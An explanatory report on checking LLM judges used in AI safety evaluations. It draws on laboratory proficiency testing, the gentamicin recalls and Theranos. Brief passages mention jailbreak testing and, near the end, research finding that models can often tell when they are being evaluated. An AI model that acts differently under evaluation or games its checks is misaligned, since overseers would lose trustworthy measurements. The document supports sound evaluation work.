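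*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise, which tested two chatbots in ten languages on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran the main tests, and an LLM judge labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable. The participating institutes then had people label the answers in the languages they knew.

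The judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The most common reason was that an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The chatbot explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the annotator thought it encouraged the user.

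The third exercise moved from single answers to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language in nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two LLM judges marked the full record of each agent's actions as pass or fail. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

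Some of these disagreements were clear mistakes by a judge. One judge noted that an agent had started a harmful task and still classified the result as an "outright refusal". Others came from unclear rules. If an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, annotators failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. UK AISI concluded that judges "cannot currently reliably replace human evaluators" for this kind of work, although this conclusion refers to the models of the time.

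The human labels had problems too. Seah and colleagues found that annotators sometimes disagreed about the same record, and that in unclear cases some chose "not applicable" while others still chose pass or fail. In the language exercise, the Canadian team that checked the Cantonese answers realised that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described an offence, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

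Languages are hard to compare because the judge was the same for all of them but the annotators were different. A high rate of disagreement in Japanese could mean that the judge was bad at Japanese or that the Japanese annotators were stricter. Both exercises are closer to one laboratory checking its analyser against several reference methods than to a proficiency test, in which many instruments are checked against one reference.

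### The same judge in two countries

In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes published a closer comparison, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They gave three agents 12 office and customer-service tasks involving sensitive data. Both institutes used the same agents, tasks, judge model and scoring criteria, but each built its own software to run the tests.

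People checked about a tenth of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 99.3% of them in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea, much higher rates than in the earlier exercises. One likely reason is that the criteria were narrow and factual. For example, the judge had to decide whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords for software), instead of whether it disclosed "sensitive information".

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. The agents met most criteria, so a judge that always answered "met" would have agreed with the Korean institute's actual judge about 81% of the time. Errors also add up over a run, which had about 11 criteria on average. In Singapore, agreement was 99.3% on single criteria but 91.7% on complete runs. Korea's 95.6% agreement on single criteria would fall to about 60% on complete runs if the errors were spread evenly, though they probably cluster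 in difficult runs.

The institutes' final scores differed much more. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent met every correctness criterion. The fourth column is a recalculation, explained below.

| Agent | Author of tasks | Singapore | Singapore, unfinished runs counted as failures | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 38.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| B | Singapore | 58.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
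| C | Singapore | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| A | Korea | 71.4 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| B | Korea | 74.5 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| C | Korea | 65.4 | 56.7 | 50.0 |

Singapore stopped an agent after 60 steps and excluded unfinished runs from its percentages. Korea used a different limit, which no run reached. If Singapore had counted its 17 unfinished runs as failures, most of the gap for agents B and C on the Korean tasks would disappear.

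That doesn't explain agent B's results on Singapore's tasks, where all runs finished. The institutes used different tools and simulated the user differently, so the agent may have behaved differently. The judge may also have made different mistakes. The final scores can't separate these causes, because each institute's judge read only the records of that institute's runs. If both judges had also scored one set of finished records, any difference in those scores would have come from the grading.

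The disagreements between the judge and the human annotators again show why the rules matter. One agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing secrets, but it read only the issues' titles. The judge credited it with safe behaviour, but the human annotator chose "not applicable" because the agent had never seen the secrets it was supposed to protect.

### Two companies test each other's models

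In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that OpenAI found its o3 and o4-mini models resisted jailbreaks better than Anthropic's Claude models. An automated grader scored the jailbreak attempts for harm, and OpenAI's main measure was the average score of the 10% most harmful attempts.

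An average over the worst cases magnifies grading errors. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 jailbreak attempts, but the grader wrongly gives 20 of its answers the maximum harm score. The average safety score over all attempts falls from 1.00 to 0.98. But if the reported score averages only the 100 attempts that the grader scored as least safe, it includes all 20 errors and falls to 0.80. A grader that misread one company's style of answer slightly more often could therefore create a large gap between the scores of two equally safe models.

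OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their models, which is useful for finding weaknesses that a developer has missed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the companies compared notes because no single team can explore all the possible test scenarios. But to compare graders, both companies' graders would need to score the same answers. That would show how much of the gap between o3 and Claude came from OpenAI's grader.

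### Rules for AI evaluators

Governments have started to regulate the organisations that test AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several American measures. From 2028, Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act, licensed evaluators would assess large developers every six months.

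Documenting a method doesn't show that it is accurate. American medical laboratories also have to document their procedures, but three times a year they must show that those procedures give the right answers. The same requirement would suit AI evaluators and give a licensing body some evidence beyond paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the bills acknowledge a lack of standards for assessing evaluators.

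The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, has published guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample and considering several judges or rubrics. It doesn't recommend that evaluators compare their graders on a shared set of outputs. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists precise and repeatable measurement of AI risks among its research priorities.

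### A round for automated graders

Suppose five organisations each have an LLM judge that scores how well an agent protects private data, from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. An organiser sends them the same 240 finished transcripts. For the result to be meaningful, each organisation must treat the transcripts like live traffic, using its normal model, prompt and parser. Five specialists score the same transcripts independently, without seeing the judges' scores.

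The panel's average would be a poor reference for some transcripts. If the specialists give 20, 25, 80, 85 and 90, the average is 60, but none of them thinks 60 is right. The organiser could use only transcripts that at least four of the five specialists place on the same side of the pass mark. This resembles the American rule for yes-or-no laboratory tests, under which a sample counts only if at least 80% of participants or of a group of expert laboratories agree on the answer.

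Suppose 40 transcripts fail this requirement. The organiser should report the judges' scores on them separately, because these scores show which judges are strict and which are lenient in unclear cases. It should also ask the specialists why they disagreed. If the criteria didn't cover cases where an agent never saw the private data, the organiser can add a "not applicable" option for both people and judges. The organiser should use only the panel to decide which transcripts to exclude, since excluding those that were difficult for the judges would make the judges look better than they are.

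The remaining 200 transcripts include 100 that the panel passed and 100 that it failed. To set σ, the organiser decides how large an average error would make a judge unfit for use. If that error is 9 points, σ is 3, so that an error of 9 points gives a z-score of 3. The results in the table are invented. A positive error means that the judge was too lenient.

| Judge | Average error, failed transcripts | Average error, passed transcripts | Overall error | Overall z |
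|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | +9.9 | +4.5 | +7.2 | 2.4 |
| C | −0.6 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| D | +12.3 | +6.9 | +9.6 | 3.2 |
| E | +8.4 | −7.8 | +0.3 | 0.1 |

Judge D needs action and judge B gets a warning. Judge E has the best overall score but is too lenient on bad transcripts (z = 2.8) and too harsh on good ones (z = −2.6). The organiser should therefore score the two groups separately.

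If the organiser used the five judges' own average and standard deviation instead of a panel to save money, no judge could fail. The average error is 3.5 points and the standard deviation is 4.7, so judge D's z-score would be 1.3. When n participants supply both the average and the standard deviation, the largest possible z-score is (n − 1) ÷ √n, which is 1.8 for five participants. A z-score of 3 is possible only with at least 11 participants. Consensus would be even less trustworthy if several judges used the same underlying model and shared its errors.

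A human panel's scores have uncertainty, like the reference values in NPL's comparison. Some specialists grade more harshly than others. If their personal averages have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of five specialists has a standard error of 4 ÷ √5, or 1.8 points. Adding more transcripts doesn't reduce this error, because a harsh specialist is harsh on all of them.

ISO 13528, the international standard for the statistics of proficiency testing, treats an assigned value as precise enough if its standard uncertainty is at most 0.3σ, which here is 0.9 points. Otherwise the organiser can add the uncertainty to the denominator. The panel in the example is too small to meet the limit, so the denominator becomes √(3² + 1.8²), or 3.5, and judge D's score falls from 3.2 to 2.7, which leads only to a warning.

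The organiser could solve this by recruiting 20 specialists and having a different group of five score each transcript. Each person would then score 60 transcripts instead of 240, so the total would still be 1,200 human scores. Differences in how harshly people score would average out over 20 people, and the standard error would fall to about 0.9.

A round needs many transcripts to estimate each judge's average error precisely. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points across transcripts, its average error over 100 transcripts has a standard error of 1.5 points. With only five transcripts, the number of samples in a laboratory round, the standard error would be 6.7 points, more than twice σ.

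In the months between rounds, an organisation can have its judge re-score the transcripts every day, using them as anchor items with the panel's scores as labels from outside the team. The organiser still needs new transcripts for each round, because a team that knows the old answers can adjust its judge to match them.

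## The gentamicin recalls of 2016 and 2017: when the laboratories compared share one fault

Hospitals measure the level of the antibiotic gentamicin in patients' blood because its safe range is narrow. Too little leaves an infection untreated, and too much can harm the kidneys and cause permanent hearing loss. In 2016 and 2017, an Australian laboratory using a Roche test twice reported wrong gentamicin levels, first too high and then too low. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* reconstructs how the laboratory's control samples and proficiency testing missed both errors.

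### Two errors in opposite directions

On May 25, 2016, Roche told customers that some lots of its gentamicin test gave patient results 15% to 20% too high. The laboratory switched to a Thermo Fisher test a week later. Roche worked on a correction, which it described in a notice to French customers, *Reprise de la distribution du réactif ONLINE TDM Gentamicin* (2016). Roche measured 182 samples with the faulty test and with another Roche method that had stayed stable, and the faulty test read about 27% higher. Multiplying its results by 0.8 reduced the difference to about 2%. Roche told laboratories to program this factor into their analysers for all current and future lots.

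The Australian laboratory went back to the Roche test, with the factor applied, on October 20. Its results were now about 20% too low. A patient with a true level of 2.0 mg/L would have had a result of about 1.6 mg/L, which could lead a doctor to raise a dose that was already high enough. The Australian regulator recalled the test again on March 20, 2017. Doctors later reviewed 12 months of patient records and reported no harm.

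Roche's *Increased recovery of patient results with ONLINE TDM Gentamicin assay* (2017), dated nine weeks before the second Australian recall, explains the mistake. Fresh blood containing gentamicin is scarce, so Roche had calculated the factor from frozen samples kept at −20 °C. After customers complained of low results, it tested new samples kept at −80 °C, which gave correct results without any factor. The way Roche had stored the original samples had evidently affected their results. The notice doesn't show how much of the original error was real, but storage can't explain all of it, because patients' results did rise before the first recall.

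### Controls, warnings and new targets

The laboratory used two control samples with target values of 6.76 and 1.56 mg/L. Their SDs were 3.1% and 3.8% of those targets, so a 15% error should have moved the results by 4 or 5 SD and triggered an alarm almost immediately. Yet before the first recall, the control results broke none of the laboratory's main rejection rules.

One possible reason is that the controls, like those in the Nanjing creatinine case, were not commutable. ICIJ's *Recall of ONLINE TDM Gentamicin assay and Preciest TDM I Calibrator*, a journalists' copy of the Australian regulator's notice, reports that one lot of Roche's control material didn't show the error. The laboratory used controls from another manufacturer, but they may have behaved the same way. Alternatively, the fault may already have been present when the laboratory last set its targets, in January 2016. Patient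 results at a second laboratory in the same network suggest that the fault had begun there by November 2015. The published data don't show which explanation is correct.

The controls did give some warning. Their results violated another rule ten times before the recall, but the laboratory treated that rule only as a warning, and the violations disappeared when staff repeated the tests. After the switch in October, several control results fell below the lower limit. The laboratory was still using tight limits from the Thermo Fisher test while it collected data on the revised Roche test, so staff noted the violations and waited.

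The study attributes the missed second error mainly to the laboratory's practice of adjusting control targets after a change of method. Roche had done something similar, since the 0.8 factor came with new target values for its controls, according to ICIJ's *Recall of ONLINE TDM Gentamicin*. Suppose a control reads 5.00 before the change and 4.00 with the factor. If the target also moves from 5.00 to 4.00, the control passes whether the factor is right or wrong.

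Laboratories can't simply stop resetting targets, because a control's results often shift with a new reagent lot even when patients' results don't. *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* examined 88 lot changes, of which 57 moved the control's mean by more than 1 SD and 22 by more than 3 SD. Many of these shifts would have caused repeated false alarms under the old targets.

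Giannoli and colleagues therefore allow a reset if the laboratory first looks for the cause, documents the change, and checks its results against a peer group or proficiency testing. They consider a reset without investigation unacceptable. The Australian laboratory had a similar rule for new lots and changed a target only if the shift was large and its proficiency testing results were acceptable. But those results were acceptable only because the other laboratories in the comparison had the same fault.

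### A peer group with one reagent

Australia's proficiency testing programme compares each laboratory's result with the median of its peer group, the laboratories that use the same method. *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment* (2011) explains why organisers do this. In many investigations, about half of the test samples were not commutable, meaning that different methods can react differently to the same processed material. Laboratories that use the same method should be affected alike, so comparing them with each other removes the effect. This comparison reveals a laboratory that uses the method incorrectly, but not a bad reagent that the whole group uses.

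If a sample contains 5.0 mg/L and the other laboratories in its group report about 5.9, a laboratory that reports 5.9 gets a perfect score. A laboratory still using an older, accurate lot would report 5.0 and appear to be wrong.

The programme's reports showed a clear gap between the Roche group and other methods. Laboratories probably attributed it to a matrix effect, meaning a reaction to the processed material that wouldn't occur with patients' blood. A matrix effect could reasonably explain a constant gap, but the Roche group's results were far below the others after the revised test was introduced. The gentamicin study recommends investigating any such change in the gap between methods, especially for a test that laboratories have used for years.

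Unprocessed human serum can show whether an error comes from the method or from the test material. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which a German organiser sent laboratories four unprocessed human sera along with two ordinary processed samples. If a method is wrong by a similar amount on both kinds of sample, the error is probably real, but if it is wrong only on the processed ones, the material is probably the cause. An earlier study of three hormones, *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment*, used the same approach and found two combinations of hormone and method for which the processed samples were unsuitable.

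However, one such comparison doesn't validate later batches. Some other batches of processed material gave much larger errors than the two that Vierbaum and colleagues compared directly with fresh sera. The approach would also have been difficult for gentamicin because fresh samples were scarce, which is why Roche used frozen ones.

### What the patients' results showed

The gentamicin study also tested whether patient-based quality control would have caught the errors. A moving average of 100 patient results crossed its upper limit on March 20, 2016, two months before the recall. A second chart, which counted unusually high results, crossed its limit a week earlier. At the second laboratory, the moving average crossed its limit on November 13, 2015, more than six months before the recall.

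Neither chart detected the later, negative shift at the first laboratory. At the second, only the count of high results detected the shift, five days before the recall. The study attributes the failure to the large differences in gentamicin levels between patients. At the first laboratory, the limits for the moving average were 40% above and below the mean, while the error was 20%.

With limits that wide, an error of 20% has only about a 7% chance of pushing any one block of 100 results past the limit. The March 2016 alarm was therefore probably due partly to chance or to a change in the patients. The study suggests pooling results from several sites to get narrower limits, but the sites would need to use the same reagent lot.

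### Resetting a grader's baseline

A team that changes its LLM judge often has to move the centre line on its control chart, or the chart will signal the same known change every day. But the team can then lose track of how far the judge's scores have moved in total. In the invented example below, the team re-scores a fixed set of anchor items that people gave an average of 70 points.

| Judge in use | Average score on anchors | Centre line after reset | Distance from centre line | Bias against human labels |
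|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: original | 71 | 71 | 0 | +1 |
| April: new model | 74 | 74 | 0 | +4 |
| July: new prompt | 76 | 76 | 0 | +6 |
| October: new model | 79 | 79 | 0 | +9 |

The chart looks perfect after every reset, although the judge has become 8 points more lenient since January. The team needs the movable centre line to detect the next change, but it should also chart the last column, which no reset affects. *Who Drifted* computes its baseline only once, before monitoring starts, which preserves the long-term comparison.

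A reset is justified if the team knows what changed, has scored the same live outputs with both versions of the judge, and finds the new version's bias relative to human labels tolerable. If the human standard has changed, the team should relabel the anchors first. An unexplained alarm doesn't justify a reset, even if the new scores are steady, because a fault can also produce steady scores.

Correcting the scores carries a separate risk, because the correction may not work on new data. Roche tested its correction factor on the same 182 samples it had used to calculate it, so the test was almost bound to succeed (1.27 × 0.8 is 1.02). A team that subtracts 4 points from a new judge's scores should estimate that correction on outputs that resemble its live traffic, then test it on a separate set with human labels.

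*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends recording a model's provider, name, version, numerical precision, batch size and hardware. Researchers should re-run a fixed audit set whenever the provider, version, precision or settings change, and pause or go back to the earlier setup if reliability gets much worse. For each reset of a grader's baseline, the team should also keep:

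- the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved it
- the old and new prompt, rubric, parser and threshold
- the old and new centre lines and control limits
- both versions' scores for every anchor item, with the raw responses
- the results of the parallel run on live outputs

The human labels need a similar record. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes how experts at Netflix revise the labelling guidelines when the same kind of problem keeps appearing in the weekly human review. The raters and the judges both follow these guidelines, so a revision changes both sides of the comparison. This keeps the judges in line with current policy, but their agreement with the raters could stay high while the pass rate changes for reasons unrelated to the product. Relabelling some old items by hand under the new guidelines would show how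 much of the change in the pass rate came from the revision.

### Repeated votes from one judge

Some teams have several LLM judges vote on each item and treat agreement as evidence that the verdict is right. The more correlated the judges' errors are, the weaker that evidence is. The correlation is 0 if one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. Like the Roche peer group, judges with highly correlated errors agree even when they are wrong.

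Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate in panels of repeated votes from a single model. The judges chose the better of two answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult comparisons. The error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

That model is a poor test of voting because it was right less than half the time. If its errors were independent, voting would make it less accurate, and five votes would have had an accuracy of about 0.43. Comparing predicted with observed accuracy across all the single-model panels gives better evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, a second dataset. Predictions that included the correlation between errors were off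 by 0.8 and 0.4 points.

This beta-binomial model assumes that items differ in difficulty. On some, nearly every vote is right, and on others nearly every vote is wrong. A beta distribution describes how the chance of a correct vote varies between items. If the judge's overall accuracy is p and the error correlation is ρ, the distribution has the parameters

α = p · s and β = (1 − p) · s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

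The probability that exactly k of K votes are right is then

P(k) = C(K, k) · B(k + α, K − k + β) ÷ B(α, β)

Here C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes from K, and B is the beta function. The majority's accuracy is the sum of P(k) over every k above K/2.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and votes five times on each item, with an error correlation of 0.7. Then s is 0.429, α is 0.343 and β is 0.086.

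| Correct votes out of five | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 10.8% |
| **Majority correct** | **94.2%** | **80.7%** |

The four extra votes raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they make the verdicts look much more certain than they are. If the errors were independent, about one unanimous verdict in 1,000 would be wrong, but with a correlation of 0.7, about one in seven is wrong.

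### Judges from different companies

Combining different models helps less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues found that panels of judges from several model families also fell short of the accuracy that independent errors would give. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

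effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Nine judges (k = 9) with an average correlation r of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Of the 319 unanimous verdicts, 29 were wrong. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and more complex ways of combining the votes barely helped.

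Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority opinions. But shared errors also appear on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies. On 400 general comparisons between two answers, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

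The three judges' results were worse on safety data. On 300 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, they had an average accuracy of 71% and an error correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than a single judge chosen at random would be.

A model from a second provider isn't necessarily more independent than a second model from the same provider. On the general comparisons, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated (0.07) between leading models and small open-weight models. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading judges with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. It was more accurate than the three-company panel on the safety data (71.3% against 68.0%) but less accurate on the general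 comparisons (91.5% against 93.3%).

Shared errors can also distort comparisons between the models under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider or family. The paper recommends checking each judge's grades for each tested model against known correct answers.

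### Detecting drift with a panel

A panel can still help detect drift, because constant shared errors don't hide a change in one judge. Suppose three judges score the same live outputs each month. The table shows their average scores in January and three possible results for March, assuming the outputs haven't changed.

| Situation | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | A minus average of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
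| January | 72 | 70 | 74 | 0 |
| March: only A becomes harsher | 67 | 70 | 74 | −5 |
| March: all three become harsher | 67 | 65 | 69 | 0 |
| March: B and C become harsher | 72 | 65 | 69 | +5 |

If only judge A drifts, the gap between its scores and the others' changes, so you can detect the drift without human labels. A decline in the product would lower all three scores and leave the gap roughly the same. But if all three judges become harsher, the scores look the same as if the product had declined. In the last row, judge A looks like the outlier even though it is the only one that hasn't changed. A laboratory with an accurate reagent lot would have looked like an outlier among the Roche users for the same reason.

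These studies show that judges make the same errors, but none followed panels over months, so they don't show that judges drift together. Providers probably update their models on different dates, so judges from different companies are less likely to change silently at the same time. The team's own edits are a more likely cause of shared drift, since one change to a shared rubric or parser affects the whole panel. New traffic can cause a similar problem if all the judges misread the same new style of answer.

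Agreement statistics won't reliably reveal such problems. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on 20% of the items, choosing ones where a vulnerable group of judges already favored the answer that the reversal made wrong. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel of ten appeared to improve from 3.4 to 6.0 effective judges. Yet the majority verdict was right on only 79% of even the items with the strongest agreement.

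To detect drift in the whole panel, the team needs human labels on its anchor items and on a sample of recent traffic. The sample has to include items on which the panel was unanimous, because labelling only the disagreements would miss the errors that all the judges share. *JuryProbe* (2026) sends high-risk factual claims that a panel has accepted to a separate check against evidence.

The number of labels needed depends on the purpose. Hossain and colleagues' methods for adjusting the voting rule need about 100 trusted labels, but that is too few to monitor accuracy closely, because at 80% accuracy a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% between two periods, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,100 newly labelled items in each period. A team that can't label that many every month could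 use the gaps between judges as a daily alarm and save the larger human check for planned changes and quarterly reviews.

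## Theranos: when a test sample can be recognised

Theranos was an American company that promised to run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It sold tests to patients in Walgreens pharmacies from 2013 to 2016. Its own device, the Edison, never ran more than 12 kinds of test, and the company used other manufacturers' analysers for the rest. In late 2015 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that oversees American medical laboratories, inspected the company's laboratory in Newark, California. The laboratory ran control samples, kept control charts and took part in proficiency testing, so it nominally had the usual layers of quality control.

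### What the inspectors found

In one month of 2014, 29% of the control results from Theranos's Edison machines fell outside the company's own limits, and the company kept using the machines. Fortune (2016), citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the inspection report, dates the figure to October, while Business Insider's *Theranos failed to meet its own accuracy standards* dates it to February. One Edison hormone test failed 87% of its checks in February 2015.

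In March 2016 CMS (2016) sent Theranos a letter proposing sanctions. According to the letter, the laboratory had no procedure until May 2014 for how many controls to run on the Edison or which results to accept. The company's data showed coefficients of variation (the SD as a percentage of the mean) between 18.7% and 63.8%. The protocol that inspectors had seen allowed up to 15% for most concentrations. Theranos responded with a new protocol that allowed up to 20%.

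The conventional analysers had problems too. Sten Westgard, in *Another thing about Theranos*, quotes the inspectors' findings on three chemistry controls. From January to April 2015, every result for all three was below the mean, about 125 in a row for each. Under the laboratory's own policy, staff were supposed to watch for ten in a row. For at least two of the controls, every result was also within 2 SD of the mean. That many values normally spread over about 5 SD, so the true SD was probably less than half the one on the chart, which made the limits too wide as well as off-centre.

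A control for prothrombin time, a test of how fast blood clots, was more than 2 SD low on 32 of 69 days. On 23 of those days, staff didn't repeat the test. On one day they ran it six times before getting an acceptable value, and on another they ran it 12 times without getting one. If the repeats were independent and the SD was right, 12 failures in a row suggest a shift of at least 2.8 SD.

Some of the paperwork was also unreliable. One log that Theranos sent to CMS dated a quality check on a batch of growth medium four days before the batch arrived, and the reviewer had not noticed.

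### Which results Theranos voided

Theranos first proposed to void patients' Edison results only from periods in which the coefficient of variation for a batch of ten control results exceeded 30%. Even at 30%, about a third of the results for a true value of 100 would fall below 70 or above 130. CMS objected that such summaries didn't address the days on which a control had failed and patients had received results anyway.

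Later that month Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 Edison results from 2014 and 2015, as the U.S. Attorney's Office recounts in its *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). Kingshuk Das, the laboratory director who reviewed the data, judged the device "unsuitable for clinical use". Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, blamed the laboratory's practices instead.

CMS imposed its sanctions in July. FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years* quotes the agency's description of "a global and long-term failure of the quality control program". The evidence included repeated shifts in the controls' target values. Theranos announced that it would lose its laboratory certificate and that its owners could not run a laboratory for at least two years.

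### What happened to the proficiency samples

The inspectors' findings on proficiency testing mostly concern poor follow-up. In one round in 2014, four of the laboratory's five results for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, were unacceptable compared with all participants' results. Theranos had no peer group for its instrument, so CMS said the laboratory should have used that comparison. Theranos seems instead to have calculated its own acceptable range from other groups' averages.

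Former employees made the more serious accusation. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran proficiency samples on other manufacturers' analysers but ran patients' samples on its own devices. When staff ran the same tests on both, Pandori saw large differences. Adam Rosendorff, another former director, was concerned that managers were unwilling to do proficiency testing properly. A federal appeals court summarised this testimony in an opinion reprinted in the Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026). The court thought parts of the testimony should have been vetted as expert evidence, but it upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and Ramesh Balwani, the company's president.

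The employees' complaints about control samples have stronger support than the accusation about proficiency samples, which rests on testimony. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, said that the Edison often failed its checks, and Holmes conceded at trial that the inspection report had vindicated this concern. Cheung also said that staff didn't use a device for patients after it failed, but Das's later review found several cases where they had reported results after a failure.

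### The rules for handling test samples

A laboratory that knows which samples are tests can easily look better than it is. Suppose its potassium results have a standard deviation of 0.2 millimoles per litre. About 13% of results will miss the true value by more than the 0.3 that American rules allow, and the laboratory will fail about 14% of its proficiency rounds. If it measures each proficiency sample four times and reports the average, the standard deviation halves and the laboratory will almost never fail. Its patients still get single measurements, and about 13% of those will miss by more than 0.3. The laboratory could also give the proficiency samples to its best technician, use a better instrument or ask another laboratory for the answer.

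American regulations prohibit all of this. Staff must test proficiency samples along with patients' samples, using the same methods and the same number of measurements. Laboratories may not compare results before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere, even if they would send a patient's sample elsewhere for confirmation.

The ban on referring proficiency samples to another laboratory conflicts with the instruction to treat them like patients' samples, and some laboratories broke it by accident. If a laboratory intentionally referred a sample, regulators had to revoke its certificate for at least a year, and they normally barred its owners from running any laboratory for two years. In 2012 Congress made the revocation optional and allowed milder sanctions. Regulations from 2014 reserve the harshest penalties for repeat offenders and for laboratories that report another laboratory's results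 as their own.

Blind samples, which look like ordinary patients' samples, make special treatment much harder. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories through the methadone clinics those laboratories served. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing barbiturates ranged from 11% to 94%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. But blind testing is expensive, because somebody has to invent a patient and a doctor's order for every sample.

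### How anchor items can get special treatment

A team can treat its anchor items differently from live traffic without meaning to. It might score the anchors in a nightly batch through a cheap endpoint, while live traffic goes through a faster one on different servers. The anchors then test a grader that never scores users' outputs, much as Theranos allegedly ran its proficiency samples on analysers that it didn't use for many patients' samples.

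Stored responses can cause the same problem. Some software saves a model's answer and returns it when an identical request arrives. Anchors are sent as identical requests by design, so in June the team could be charting verdicts saved in January. A perfectly flat chart is a warning sign if the judge's verdicts normally vary.

People can also rerun a failed check until it passes. In the earlier example with 200 anchors, a 3-point fall in agreement pushed the daily value below the limit in 38% of runs. If the team ignores an alarm unless two reruns also fail, it will act on only about 5% of days.

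The judge normally keeps no memory between requests, unlike a technician who sees the same vial every morning. It can recognise an anchor only if the text or its label has entered its training data, or if the text looks unlike live traffic. Public anchors are the most likely to be in the training data. In Zhang and Yang's study of judge replacements, the old Qwen judge recognised 12% of the research proposals and the new one 29%. An upgrade could therefore improve agreement on public anchors without making the judge better at scoring new text.

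Tuning the judge on its anchors has a similar effect on a smaller scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge of code quality that its developers tuned on ten cases, and which came to fit those cases instead of human judgement in general. A team that uses anchors as examples in the judge's prompt, or edits the prompt until the judge grades the anchors correctly, should expect the same.

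Models can also often tell a test from normal use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to classify transcripts as tests or normal use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. This doesn't show that a judge grades differently when it recognises a test. A team can check its own judge by having it score the same 400 outputs twice, once with an extra sentence about what the verdict will be used for. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average change is 0.5 points, so a 2-point effect would be clear. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get AI search engines to cite them, recommends not telling the judge which experimental condition an output came from.

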